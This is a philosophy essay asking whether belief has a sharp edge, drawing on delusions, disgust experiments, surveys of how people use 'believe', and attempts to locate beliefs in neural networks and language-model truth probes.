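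Wilkinson (2013), in *Beyond Believing Badly*, distinguishes failures that make a belief a bad one from failures that mean it isn't a belief. In chess, for example, leaving your queen where your opponent can take it for nothing is a bad move, but moving a bishop like a rook is not a chess move at all. Like Schwitzgebel, he argues that a state's origin doesn't decide whether it is a belief. On his view, whether it rests on evidence affects only how good a belief it is.

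His example, Mrs White, resembles Helton's parent who won't accept that her daughter stole cigarettes. Mrs White has strong evidence that her son is guilty of murder. She could not simply decide to believe that he is innocent, but her wish that he were could lead her to conclude that somebody else planted the knife. If she then hires a detective to find out who did, her belief makes sense of that action.

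A fantasy, by contrast, gives Ines no estimate of the chance of rain where she lives. On her way to the door, she may imagine in detail that she is strolling through Lisbon in the sun. This might make her forget the umbrella, but it would then be a cause of her action and not a reason for it, like the thought that loosened the climber's grip. If she leaves the umbrella on purpose, to keep up the game of being in Lisbon, an ordinary desire and belief explain her choice, as Langland-Hassan thinks they explain pretend play. The second premise is therefore right about fantasies but wrong about hunches and opinions biased by wishes.

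### Whether clear beliefs do all the rationalising

A defender of the region view could accept that only clear cases of belief rationalise actions, and say that the states around them explain behaviour in other ways. This reply fits some examples well. At the Grand Canyon, visitors can walk on a thick glass floor above a sheer drop, and many are terrified although they are sure that it is safe. Crane and Farkas think that the fear is enough to explain their behaviour, without anything like a belief that the glass will break. Matthews notes that most people who say that an impostor has replaced someone they love do nothing to find the missing person. Whatever leads them to say this does not give them the reasons for action that we would expect a believer to have.

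The hunch about the rain is a counterexample, because it makes taking an umbrella reasonable without being a clear case of belief. One could answer that Ines clearly believes the chance of rain is three in ten, which may be true if she has just read a forecast. But somebody who glances at the sky and feels uneasy may have no opinion about chances, and her unease still makes it sensible to take an umbrella. This reply also depends on a line between the clear cases and the rest, and on the region view we cannot draw that line exactly. It works for fantasy and fear, but it cannot be the whole answer.

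### Reasons that apply in some decisions and not in others

Another reply is that rationalising comes in degrees. Reasons do vary in strength. If the chance of rain is 0.3, carrying the umbrella saves Ines 2 on average; at 0.15 it saves her 0.5, and at 0.1 it saves her nothing. Davidson also stressed that what later looks like *the* reason for an action was often only one of many considerations when the person decided. But reasons vary in strength even for somebody with a definite credence, so this variation does not show how an in-between state could rationalise anything.

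For that, Ines's state must be mixed. Suppose that at breakfast, when she advises her husband about hanging out the washing, she treats the chance of rain as 0.3. Ten minutes later, hurrying out of the door, she treats it as 0.05. She has no new evidence, and she moves back and forth like this whenever the weather comes up, so there is no single figure that she accepts. She ought to take the umbrella given the first figure, but leave it given the second. There is then no simple answer to whether her own view of the weather made it reasonable to leave the umbrella.

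If the two figures had been 0.3 and 0.15, taking the umbrella would have been reasonable on either, because both are above 0.1. A mixed state therefore makes it unclear whether an action was reasonable only when its figures support different choices. Whether they do depends on the decision. Somebody who would lose 100 by getting wet should take an umbrella at any chance above 0.01, so even 0.05 is enough.

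In the cases that remain, a defender of the list view might say that Ines has two stored beliefs and acted on the one that was active at the door. This answer is definite, but not obviously better. A defender of the region view can say that leaving the umbrella made sense given how the weather struck her as she left, but not given what she had just told her husband. Her husband would learn as much from this as from the account of two stored beliefs. The reply therefore succeeds, as long as "degrees" means that a state can give a person reasons for some decisions and not others.

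### Explaining an action by a simplified model

Crane and Farkas have another reply, because they think that ascribing a proposition to someone gives a simplified model of her state. They say the same of decision theory, which they regard as a more exact version of everyday explanation. On their view, Ines only needs to behave roughly as someone with a credence of 0.3 would, for example by taking an umbrella but not cancelling a picnic. She does not need an inner state that stands for exactly 0.3. The model shows the reasons for her choice but leaves out much of what went on in her mind.

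Davidson held that reasons must be causes, and a disposition can meet that demand even if it needs an event to set it off. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued that because a disposition does nothing until it is triggered, a stored representation has to do the causing. But Davidson pointed out that people properly say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, although some event must have triggered the collapse. Similarly, a driver signals because he wants to arrive safely and has just noticed his turning.

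A causal explanation can also be true without using the terms of the underlying scientific law. If the *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5 and the *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13, then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about page numbers. So it can be true that Ines took her umbrella because she thought it might rain, even if the full causal explanation is about nerve cells and includes nothing about rain.

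Cases where two models fit are harder. Suppose Ines leaves the umbrella at home one morning, and she both thinks rain is unlikely and finds the umbrella ugly. Davidson would say there is a fact about why she left it, and that she might be wrong about it herself. For example, a man may think he is poisoning Charles to save him pain when he really wants Charles out of the way. Crane and Farkas doubt that discovering a belief always differs from forming one, and they have the same doubt about reasons. They quote the historian John Forrester's remark that the true reason for a decision may become apparent only afterwards.

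The test that helped distinguish belief from taste in the case of the man who invites men to conferences often works here too. If a bad forecast would have made Ines take the umbrella and a prettier umbrella would not, then her view of the weather explains her choice. A model can therefore supply a person's actual reason rather than just one that would suit her, but it has to be right about what she would have chosen in other circumstances as well as what she did choose.

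### Whether belief has to be rational

Bortolotti rejects the assumption behind the objection, that a state must meet some standard of rationality to be a belief. Ordinary people have many views that conflict with their other views, ignore the evidence, or fail to guide their actions. She argues that a standard strict enough to exclude delusions would also exclude many of these ordinary views, and that relaxing it to include them would include delusions too. She concludes that both are beliefs, and that irrationality never prevents a state from being a belief.

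Wilkinson thinks this gives too much weight to how people ordinarily talk. If belief is an important notion in a theory of the mind, the theory may show that people often use the word loosely. He accepts that a healthy person who does not act on an opinion she professes may not, strictly speaking, believe it. Tumulty agrees with Bortolotti that either both the delusions and the ordinary views count as beliefs or neither does, but suggests that people may not quite believe either. We don't have to find some other state of mind that they are in instead, just as we don't have to find another song when somebody is so far out of tune that she isn't quite singing "Tea for Two".

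Bortolotti argues convincingly against the claim that each belief must rest on good evidence or fit with the person's other beliefs. Mrs White's view of her son does neither very well, yet it is hard to deny that she believes it. The argument is weaker against Davidson, because his requirement applies to a person's mind as a whole.

Davidson compared ascribing beliefs with measuring length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If sticks regularly broke this rule, we would no longer know what it meant to give them lengths. He thought that we can likewise ascribe a belief only as part of a pattern that is mostly consistent and mostly true. A man who says "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars shows that he believes it only if, among other things, he understands the question and means to answer it. People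 can be wrong and irrational about a good deal, but in Davidson's words "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about".

Mrs White meets this requirement easily. We can understand her mistake about the knife because she is right about much else, including what knives are and what courts do with murderers. Bortolotti's examples of particular irrational beliefs are therefore compatible with Davidson's view.

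Davidson's view gives little support to a sharp boundary around belief. He did not say how much consistency a person needs in order to have beliefs. He wrote that we give up the chance of treating others as persons "to the extent that" we fail to find a coherent pattern in their attitudes and actions, which suggests a matter of degree. He also accepted that several interpretations of one person may do about equally well, with no objective grounds for choosing between them. The claim that each proposition is either on a person's list of beliefs or off it therefore needs an argument beyond his account.

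### What belief can shade into

The region view can answer the objection if a state's closeness to belief depends on how wide a range of a person's decisions it guides in the way a belief would. Hunches, half-beliefs and wishful opinions are then near belief, because people rely on them in at least some of their choices. A fantasy is not, even if it is vivid and its content closely matches something other people believe. The objection would still apply to a region view that counted every resemblance to belief, including shared content or strong feeling, as closeness to it.

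*The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* proposes an account of believing that fits this version of the region view. It suggests that to believe something is to be able to act, think or feel in the light of a putative fact, which may or may not be true. It also denies that believings are separate things inside a person. A woman who owns twenty books has twenty possessions, but it makes little sense to ask how many "ownings" she has, and the paper argues that believing is similar. It makes the same point about abilities, such as being able to speak Portuguese. A person can speak Portuguese well enough to order lunch but not to argue with a landlord. If believing is an ability of this kind, a person could have it in some parts of her life and lack it in others.

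Price's boy, who pretends that the fur rug is a bear, shows how one might tell whether a state has begun to make action reasonable in the way belief does. In the drawing room he would walk past the rug to get a biscuit. In the dark passage he refuses to move, but that alone doesn't show that he has started to believe in the bear. He may be like the visitors on the glass floor, who could sensibly avoid it just because being terrified is unpleasant. His reaction when his little sister sets off down the passage without him would reveal more. If he only wants to avoid being afraid, he has no reason to stop her. If he calls her back so that the bear won't get her, he is treating the bear as really there, and he is a good deal closer to believing in it.

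## Evidence from delusions, experiments and everyday speech

Philosophers invented Juliet, Ines and most of the other believers discussed so far, so they could decide how each would behave. Psychiatrists meet real people whose behavior matches their words even less. A person with the Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced somebody close to him, usually his partner or a relative. A person with the Cotard delusion says that she is dead, that she no longer exists, or that her organs are missing. These patients seem to mean what they say, but many do little about it. Tumulty gives the example of a woman who says that somebody has kidnapped her husband and left a double in his place. She doesn't report this to the police, and she calmly shares a bed with the supposed double.

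Psychologists can partly explain where the idea of an impostor comes from. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) describes the leading theory, on which people recognise faces in two ways, one conscious and one emotional. Some people with brain injuries can't tell familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, yet their skin still responds to the familiar ones. The psychologists Ellis and Young predicted that Capgras patients would show the reverse, and later tests confirmed this. A patient can see that a woman looks exactly like his wife, but he doesn't feel the usual familiarity. Most people would still reject the idea of an impostor as far too unlikely, so the theory adds a second fault, in how the patient evaluates strange experiences.

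The theory doesn't fit every patient. Currell and colleagues found 34 cases of Capgras in the records of a mental health service in north London, and in seven the patient thought someone other than a relative or partner had been replaced. One spoke of the whole population of Great Britain being replaced, though most of those people can never have felt familiar to the patient. Where the theory does fit, it explains why the idea of an impostor occurs to the patient and why he doesn't dismiss it, but philosophers still disagree about whether he believes it.

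### How often patients act on what they say

Psychiatrists long thought that deluded patients seldom act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler wrote in 1924 that patients who claim to be dogs do not bark. Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, found this view in many textbooks but hardly any data on it, so they interviewed 83 deluded patients soon after their admission to London hospitals. Each patient chose the delusion that mattered most to them and said what it had led them to do or stop doing in the past month.

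Sixty per cent reported at least one such action, and 20 per cent reported three or more. Thirty-five per cent had tried to stop whatever they thought was happening, a quarter had tried to protect themselves, and 18 per cent had hit somebody. The researchers also questioned relatives, social workers and others who knew 59 of the patients. A panel of clinicians judged whether the behaviour these people described fitted the patient's delusions. In 28 of the 59 cases it definitely or probably fitted the main delusion, and in 45 it fitted at least one delusion. *Acting on delusions in patients suffering from schizophrenia* (Patel, 2019) later used the same interview schedule and found that 51 of 77 patients (66 per cent) had acted on their delusions.

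These figures refute the claim that deluded people hardly ever act on what they say. But one action in a month is a low standard for belief. Someone who really thought her neighbours were poisoning her food would probably act on that at every meal. The samples may also overstate how often deluded people act, because strange behaviour is one reason people are admitted to hospital, and a person who quietly tells her family that she is dead may never be admitted.

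Wessely and colleagues found no association between what patients said they had done and what other people had seen them do. A 22-year-old woman believed that people were using occult powers against her but denied having done anything about it. Her parents said that she had attacked them, climbed out of a window to get away, and complained to the police about their diabolic powers. A 30-year-old woman, who believed that the people in her neighbourhood were impostors, said that she had asked them who they really were and had looked for somewhere else to live. Her sister had noticed only that she bought food in certain shops and ate products for diabetics, although she wasn't diabetic.

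An observer can easily miss that someone is acting on a delusion. One man wore a green tie because he thought that the IRA was watching him and that the tie would protect him, which nobody could have known just by looking at him. Other delusions have few obvious consequences for action. Researchers counted a patient who said that thoughts entered his mind "from spaces in the air" as not having acted on his belief, because they couldn't think of anything that would follow logically from it. Similarly, it is hard to say what a woman with the Cotard delusion, who thinks she is dead, should do differently. Her ordinary conduct is therefore weaker evidence that she doesn't believe her delusion than that of the woman who shares her bed with someone she thinks is a double.

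Evidence about Capgras in particular is thinner. In the 34 cases Currell and colleagues collected, 14 patients thought that the impostor meant them harm and six had been verbally hostile, but the records mentioned no physical violence. This doesn't show that violence is very rare, because even if one such patient in twelve were violent, a random sample of 34 would contain none about one time in twenty. Currell and colleagues also looked only for hostility towards the supposed impostor. They didn't count how many patients had searched for the missing person, though it is the lack of searching that philosophers find so puzzling.

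Some Capgras patients act as one would expect a believer to act. Zigic and Aljukic (2025), in *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, describe an 84-year-old man who accused his wife of being another woman, demanded to see her identity card and threatened to report her to the police. When she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025), in *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, reviewed 16 published cases of severe violence by people with delusions of this type, 13 of whom had Capgras. They searched only for violent cases, so their review can't show how common violence is. It does show that some patients take the idea of an impostor very seriously, so a theory of delusion can't assume that all patients behave like Tumulty's calm one.

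### Rival accounts of the patient's state

Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defended the view that delusions are beliefs in 2005. Bortolotti agrees, and holds that plenty of ordinary beliefs are just as irrational. Most scientists also call delusions beliefs. *Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett 2024), an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, introduces them as beliefs that the evidence doesn't properly support and that resist counterevidence. This view makes sense of the man who demanded his wife's identity card. He believed that she wasn't his wife, expected the card to prove it, and wanted to know who she was.

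The main objection to counting delusions as beliefs is that many of them don't do what beliefs do. In *The Causal Role Argument*, Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014) call this the argument from causal role, and they think it fails. Someone who holds that delusions are beliefs can explain some of the missing actions. A man may not ring the police about his wife because he expects them to laugh at him or send him back to hospital, just as stingy Joe says nothing about his beer. But such explanations work less well for the woman who calmly goes to bed beside a man she takes for a stranger, and shows no fear of him and no grief for her husband.

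Gregory Currie argues instead that a deluded patient imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife and mistakes this imagining for a belief. The patient would then be sincere but mistaken when he says he believes it. Imagining usually has only a limited effect on what people do, which would explain why he doesn't look for his wife.

*Imagination and delusion* objects that people who think they believe something tend to come to believe it. A patient who is convinced that he believes in the impostor should start drawing conclusions from the impostor's existence, and Currie has to explain why he doesn't. Self-deceived people are an exception, because they can be wrong about what they believe for years. Currie could say that delusion is another exception, but he would then need to find out what keeps the imagining from becoming a belief. He also has to explain the man who broke down the bathroom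 door. Perhaps some patients only imagine an impostor and others come to believe in one. In *Doxasticism and Delusion*, Noordhof notes that many people on each side of the debate allow for such a mixture, and he calls these the weak versions of their positions.

Andy Egan classifies delusions as "bimaginations", a separate category of states with some features of belief and some of imagination. For example, a patient says that his wife is an impostor and may be hostile to her, as a believer would be, but he keeps the idea apart from much of his other reasoning, as people do with things they imagine. A bimagination is still a definite kind of state, so someone who thinks that the mind holds a list of stored beliefs could accept Egan's view and add a second list for bimaginations.

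Schwitzgebel and Tumulty also place delusions between belief and other states, but they don't think that the patient must be in some further definite state. Tumulty extends this to the content of the delusion, doubting that the woman with the double takes any attitude at all to the exact proposition that somebody has kidnapped her husband and replaced him. We need this proposition to describe what the woman says, but it may not be a good description of anything she thinks. If Tumulty is right, Currie and Egan are both mistaken to hold the content fixed and ask which attitude the woman has to it.

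If Egan is right that there is a single state of bimagination, patients with similar delusions should resemble one another in which features of belief they have and lack. If Tumulty is right that patients just fall short of belief in various ways, one might assert the delusion and never act on it, while another might act on it and deny having done so. The disagreement between patients and their relatives in the London study suggests a good deal of variety. But those patients had many different delusions, so a fair test would need a large group with the same one.

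Bayne and Pacherie used a dispositional account of belief to defend the view that delusions are beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Tumulty use the same kind of account to deny it. In *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, Tumulty argues that Bayne and Pacherie's defence fails. A dispositional account has to specify which dispositions belong to belief, and she thinks it can do this only by relying on what people ordinarily expect of a believer. Deluded patients don't meet these expectations. How far they fall short depends on how much weight people give to conduct compared with speech, which a survey can help to measure.

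Tumulty's own test is how a person responds to a challenge. Suppose a friend points out to the patient that the supposed double knows things only her husband could know. If she replies that the double must have read her husband's diaries, she is defending a claim about the world, however badly. If she doesn't answer the objection and carries on as before, we have less reason to think the idea will guide what she does later. Tumulty gives the example of a man who takes a pattern of lit lamps as proof that his wife is unfaithful. The pattern is terrible evidence, but he may be able to explain why he thinks the lamps carry messages, and in doing so he treats the question as one that evidence can settle.

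This test also suggests how talking therapy could help someone who doesn't fully believe her delusion. A therapist might get her to notice that she sleeps soundly beside the man she calls an impostor. She could then give up the rest of the idea, because she already lives as if it were false. Or she could take it more seriously for a while, until she saw what that would commit her to. Tumulty thinks ordinary conversation often works like this. When people tell someone that she believes something, they hold her to it, and she may change her behaviour to match.

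Bortolotti's *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (2011) replies to Tumulty and Schwitzgebel and rejects the idea that delusions are failed attempts at believing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who share her view stress that delusions, like beliefs, help to explain and predict what patients do on purpose. The London figures give this reply some support, because so many patients had done something that fitted their delusions. But delusions could still be half-way states, since Ines's hunch also explained why she took her umbrella.

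Clutton, in *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, argues that delusions are beliefs because of how patients experience them, and drops the requirement that beliefs meet standards of rationality or behaviour. This is close to Hume's idea that belief is something felt. On this view, the woman with the double counts as a believer if the idea strikes her as true. But we would have to rely on her account of how it strikes her, and if Currie is right, she may be mistaken about that.

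Wilkinson's *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) argues that part of the disagreement arises because most people in the debate picture a representation inside the patient and then ask what kind it is. We could instead ask whether the patient believes what her words suggest, without assuming that there is a representation to classify. The question of what kind of representation it is must have an answer on a list view, but it need not have one on the region view.

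*The doxastic status of delusion and the limit* (2018) argues that calling states "more or less belief-like" doesn't help scientists connect a patient's experience with what happens in her brain, and it recommends studying how delusions arise. Ellis and Young's work on face recognition does explain more about the Capgras delusion than any label does. But describing delusions by degrees can still be useful to scientists if they record each degree separately. They could measure how firmly a patient asserts the delusion, how often he acts on it and how he answers objections, and then see which of these a drug or a course of therapy changes. A single patient, however well described, can show only that sincere assertion sometimes occurs without the other features of belief.

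### Harmless things that people avoid

Healthy people also act in ways that don't fit what they say they believe, and psychologists can produce this in experiments. Paul Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1986. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) describes one in which people ate a piece of good chocolate fudge from a paper plate. The experimenters then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like a realistic piece of dog faeces. People knew that only the shape was different, but they were very reluctant to eat the piece that looked like faeces.

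People were also unwilling to drink juice after somebody had stirred a dead, sterilised cockroach in it, to eat soup from a brand-new bedpan, or to wear a clean shirt that someone they disliked had worn. They were willing to put a rubber sink stopper in their mouths, but not a piece of new rubber in the shape of vomit. They threw darts much less accurately at photographs of people they liked. Rozin and his colleagues compared this behaviour with two old principles of magic, that things which have touched go on influencing each other and that whatever is done to an image happens to the thing itself.

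Because everybody in these experiments faces the same object, researchers can measure how widespread a reaction is, which they can't do with a single patient. But to learn whether mixed states are normal or belong to a minority, they need the individual ratings as well as the average. Suppose ten people all rate a glass of juice at 8 out of 10, and their average falls to 4 after the cockroach. All ten might now give it a 4, which would mean everybody is somewhat put off. Or five might still give it an 8 and the other five a 0, which would mean half of them don't care at all.

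Gendler argues that the people in these experiments have no doubt that the objects are harmless. They say so when asked and would bet on it. They aren't deceiving themselves, because they freely admit the truth, which a self-deceived person resists doing. They also haven't forgotten it, since someone can hesitate over the soup while thinking clearly that the bedpan is sterile.

She also considers whether they want to avoid what they see as a small risk, which would be sensible if another glass of juice were available. But somebody who takes a risk is relieved when nothing goes wrong, and the dart-thrower isn't relieved to find her friend unhurt. The lack of qualms in Price's man under the ladder was a similar clue.

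Gendler concludes that such reactions come from something other than belief, which she calls an alief. An alief is a habitual response that combines how a thing appears, a feeling about it and an impulse to act. The alief about the fudge is roughly "dog faeces, disgusting, refuse to eat". It is automatic and doesn't respond to reasons, and Gendler thinks that other animals have aliefs too. Some of her examples involve no disgust or fear. On a trip to Baltimore, she borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While explaining this to him, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the money in. Similarly, people who set their watches five minutes fast still hurry when they see 9.45, even though they know it is only 9.40.

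Crane and Farkas explain the terror on the glass walkway by fear, and the reaction to the fudge by ordinary disgust, which people often feel regardless of what they believe. They note that Gendler herself mentions these feelings, and they suspect that her new word, "alief", sounds so much like "belief" because she was looking for something close to belief.

This is a good reply about the fudge, but disgust and fear can't explain the search for the wallet. Habit, which is just as familiar, could explain it, and a sense of urgency could perhaps explain the reaction to the watch. That gives Crane and Farkas several ordinary explanations in place of Gendler's single new one. Hers would be worth having if one mechanism produced all these reactions. Psychologists could test this by checking whether people who react strongly to the fudge also throw worse at faces they like and search more often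 for things they know they have left behind. If these tendencies turned out to be unrelated, "alief" would be a convenient name for several different things.

The experiments add less to the case for a fuzzy edge around belief than the delusions do. People who refuse the juice they call safe lack one of the usual dispositions of someone who believes it is safe, but disgust can excuse that, much as stinginess excuses Joe. A woman who refuses the juice will probably let a thirsty friend drink it without worrying that he will fall ill. She can believe without reservation that it is safe and still find it revolting. Gendler agrees that such cases are not in-between belief in Schwitzgebel's sense, though she finds them closer to some of Price's half-beliefs.

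### What people mean by "believe"

Tumulty and Schwitzgebel rely on what people ordinarily expect of a believer. *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (2014), by David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri, reports five studies in which people readily said that patients with delusions such as Capgras believed their delusions. It mattered most that the patient kept asserting the delusion, even if he didn't act accordingly. The studies tested philosophers' frequent assumption that ordinary speakers would hesitate to say that someone believes something if his conduct doesn't fit it.

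This result is awkward for anyone who builds an account of belief on the ordinary stereotype. If most people give sincere and repeated assertion a lot of weight, the woman with the double matches the stereotype better than Tumulty thinks. Tumulty has an answer, because she allows that people may ascribe a belief for convenience when the ascription isn't strictly true. The result matters less to Helton, who thinks that a theory may overrule ordinary talk. The studies also used short written stories. Someone who lived with a patient might give his words less weight after seeing him eat breakfast every day for a year with the person he called an impostor.

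In another survey, reported in *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences about what somebody thinks or believes. In all five places, people tended to use different verbs for religious beliefs and for beliefs about ordinary facts. English speakers, for example, tend to say that a woman "believes" that God hears her prayers but "thinks" that the shop shuts at six. People made the distinction even when the researchers kept the claim the same and changed only the setting, as if one person had learnt of an ancient flood from a sermon and another from a geology lesson.

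Many languages mark this difference, which is good evidence that speakers notice one. This gives some support to Van Leeuwen's distinction between beliefs about the Trinity and beliefs about the light switch, but like his own examples, it doesn't show whether the two beliefs work differently in the believer's mind. People might choose "believe" just to show that a claim is controversial.

In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue from everyday speech that to believe something in the ordinary sense, a person only has to think it likely, whereas asserting it outright takes something much closer to certainty. If they are right, it can be reasonable to believe that it will rain but wrong to assert that it will.

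Weatherson (2024), in a chapter called *Belief*, illustrates the argument with a television panel discussing who will win football's Champions League. One panellist says, "I think Tranmere will win." She is sincere, so she thinks Tranmere will win, and if thinking is believing, she believes it. But she may only mean that Tranmere has a better chance than any other team. If there were just five teams, she could give Tranmere a 24 per cent chance and each of the others 19 per cent. She would then believe that Tranmere will win while being 76 per cent confident that it won't.

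If a colleague had asked her simply whether Tranmere would win, she would probably have said that she didn't think so. Her confidence is the same in both conversations, and only the question has changed, as it did with Ellen and her Spanish nouns. But the football example is weaker evidence against the list view than it seems, because the panellist gives each of the five teams a definite chance, and only whether the word "think" applies depends on the question.

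The survey by Van Leeuwen and his colleagues casts some doubt on the step from thinking to believing, since people use the two verbs differently. Another problem is that English has other expressions for the attitude. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, discusses two tests that linguists use for whether a word is weak. One is how the word behaves with "not". "I don't think it will rain" usually means that I think it will stay dry, and hardly ever that I have no opinion. Clarke replies that several other everyday expressions for ascribing belief fail both tests. "Convinced" seems to be one of them, because someone who isn't convinced that it will rain need not be convinced that it won't. So even if "think" and "believe" are weak, people may still have an ordinary idea of strong belief. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* adds that those who think belief is weak have trouble explaining what it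 is to believe a statement containing "if".

Weatherson's own reason for wanting a stronger notion of belief is how belief connects to action. If Zach intends to catch a plane, believes he must leave now to do so, and has thought about it clearly, but still doesn't intend to leave, something has gone wrong. That principle makes sense if Zach treats it as settled that he must leave now, but not if this is only his best guess among five, each more likely to be wrong than right.

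Weatherson illustrates the difference with two fans of the Boston Red Sox, the baseball team that won the World Series in 2004. Each fan can take one of two bets for free. Bet A pays 50 dollars if the Red Sox win this year. Bet B pays 60 dollars if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it for granted that this was the Red Sox, so he sees that B pays more if they win and the same if they lose. Mack, who is a little unsure of the year, reasons that the Red Sox very probably won in 2004, and that B is therefore very probably the better bet. Both choose B, but Weatherson thinks that they reason in quite different ways, and that neither way is a rough version of the other.

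The difference would show if B paid only 51 dollars. Sully would still prefer B, since 51 is more than 50. Suppose Mack is 95 per cent sure that the Red Sox won in 2004. If they win this year, A gives him 50 dollars for certain, while B gives him an average of 0.95 × 51, or 48.45 dollars (ignoring the tiny chance that another team won in 2004 and wins again this year), so he should take A. In everyday English, we can say that both men think the Red Sox won in 2004, so we couldn't tell from the word "think" alone that they would choose differently.

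Taking something as given seems to differ in kind from thinking it highly likely, and the difference seems central to belief. But it need not give belief a sharp boundary. Sully may take the date as given when 50 dollars are at stake, and start to wonder about it when the prize is 50,000. Each time he either takes the date as given or considers how likely it is, but the amount that makes him switch may well depend on his mood, or on whether Mack has just been worrying aloud beside him.

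## What has been found inside neural networks

A baseball fan's choice of bet is only indirect evidence of whether he takes the date as given, because nobody can look inside his head. Researchers can record every number in an artificial neural network while it runs, change some of them, and run it again. If beliefs are separate stored items, such a network should be a good place to find one. In 1990, three researchers examined a network of only 21 units and concluded that it contained no separately stored beliefs.

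### A network that judges whether dogs have fur

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that, in the everyday idea of belief, a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, and each belief can either help to produce a thought or action or play no part in it. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on either belief or both, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which he used.

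Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that classifies sentences as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each unit sends a number to units in the next layer, and each connection multiplies that number by a weight. They coded each sentence as a row of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

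The codes show why it is hard to find the belief that dogs have fur. If every input unit feeds every hidden unit, there are 64 weights between them. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, so 32 of these weights affect the answer. "Cats have fur" also uses 32, and 24 of them are the same, because the two codes share six of their eight ones. This overlap helps explain how the network correctly answered whether cats have legs and whether they have scales, although neither sentence was in its training.

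The researchers also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part held the new fact, whereas a sentence can be added to a stored list without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of either network is the belief that dogs have fur, so it makes no sense to ask whether that belief helped to produce a particular answer. They argued that there are no beliefs if human memory works like this, which they didn't claim it does, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once took heat to be.

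The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks trained on identical sentences usually end up with different weights if they start from different random weights, so some of the differences may be unrelated to fish eggs. The overlap within a single network is more convincing evidence.

Critics suggested several places where the belief might be. One possibility was that the network stored each sentence separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet a programmer who knows the system can delete that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such storage in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect it.

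Another suggestion was that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units, which take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 when the network receives "Dogs have fur". But this pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and seldom think about it, so the pattern is at best like a judgement. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions are not separate causes. In a mind like this, nobody could say that Clouseau's belief about the hotel had an effect and his belief about the train did not.

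That reply depends on the assumption that beliefs must be separate causes, which Schwitzgebel, for one, doesn't accept. Bogdan (2015) denies that everyday psychology is committed to any definite architecture of the mind and describes it as a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary view of medium-sized objects either, and that this doesn't show there are no tables or chairs.

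These are good reasons to think that beliefs exist, but they don't support the list view. If a brain organised like this network can believe that dogs have fur, it does so without storing that belief as a separate item. Clouseau's case remains a difficulty, because we often want to know which premise somebody relied on. We could test something similar in the network by retraining it without "Dogs have legs" and checking whether it still gives the right answer about cats. This would show whether that sentence had mattered, but not whether the network had stored it separately.

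### How a truth probe works

Language models are much larger than these networks, and researchers can't find out what the models believe by the usual method of offering bets. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note that a language model can't receive its winnings and might not care about money if it could. They propose looking inside the model for a mark that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and helps determine what the model writes. Sceptics doubt that such a mark exists, because models learn by predicting the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that people keep track of the truth about many things even though evolution selected them for reproducing.

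A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements that are clearly true or false, feed them to the model, and record the numbers for the last token at a chosen layer. They then look for a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones.

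Suppose each statement had only two numbers. If the true statements average (4, 3) and the false ones (2, 1), the simplest probe takes the difference, (2, 2), as the truth direction and puts the border at the midpoint, (3, 2). A new statement with the numbers (5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (2, 0). The probe multiplies each of these numbers by the matching number in the truth direction and adds the results, which gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4. This score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. A statement at (2, 2) scores −2 and is classified as false. The researchers then test the probe on topics that were not in its training. If it was trained on statements about cities and fails on statements about plants, it probably detects something other than truth.

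The early probes were less accurate on sentences containing "not". Herrmann and Levinstein report that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes that were impressively accurate on statements the two researchers had compiled, none of which contained a negation. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

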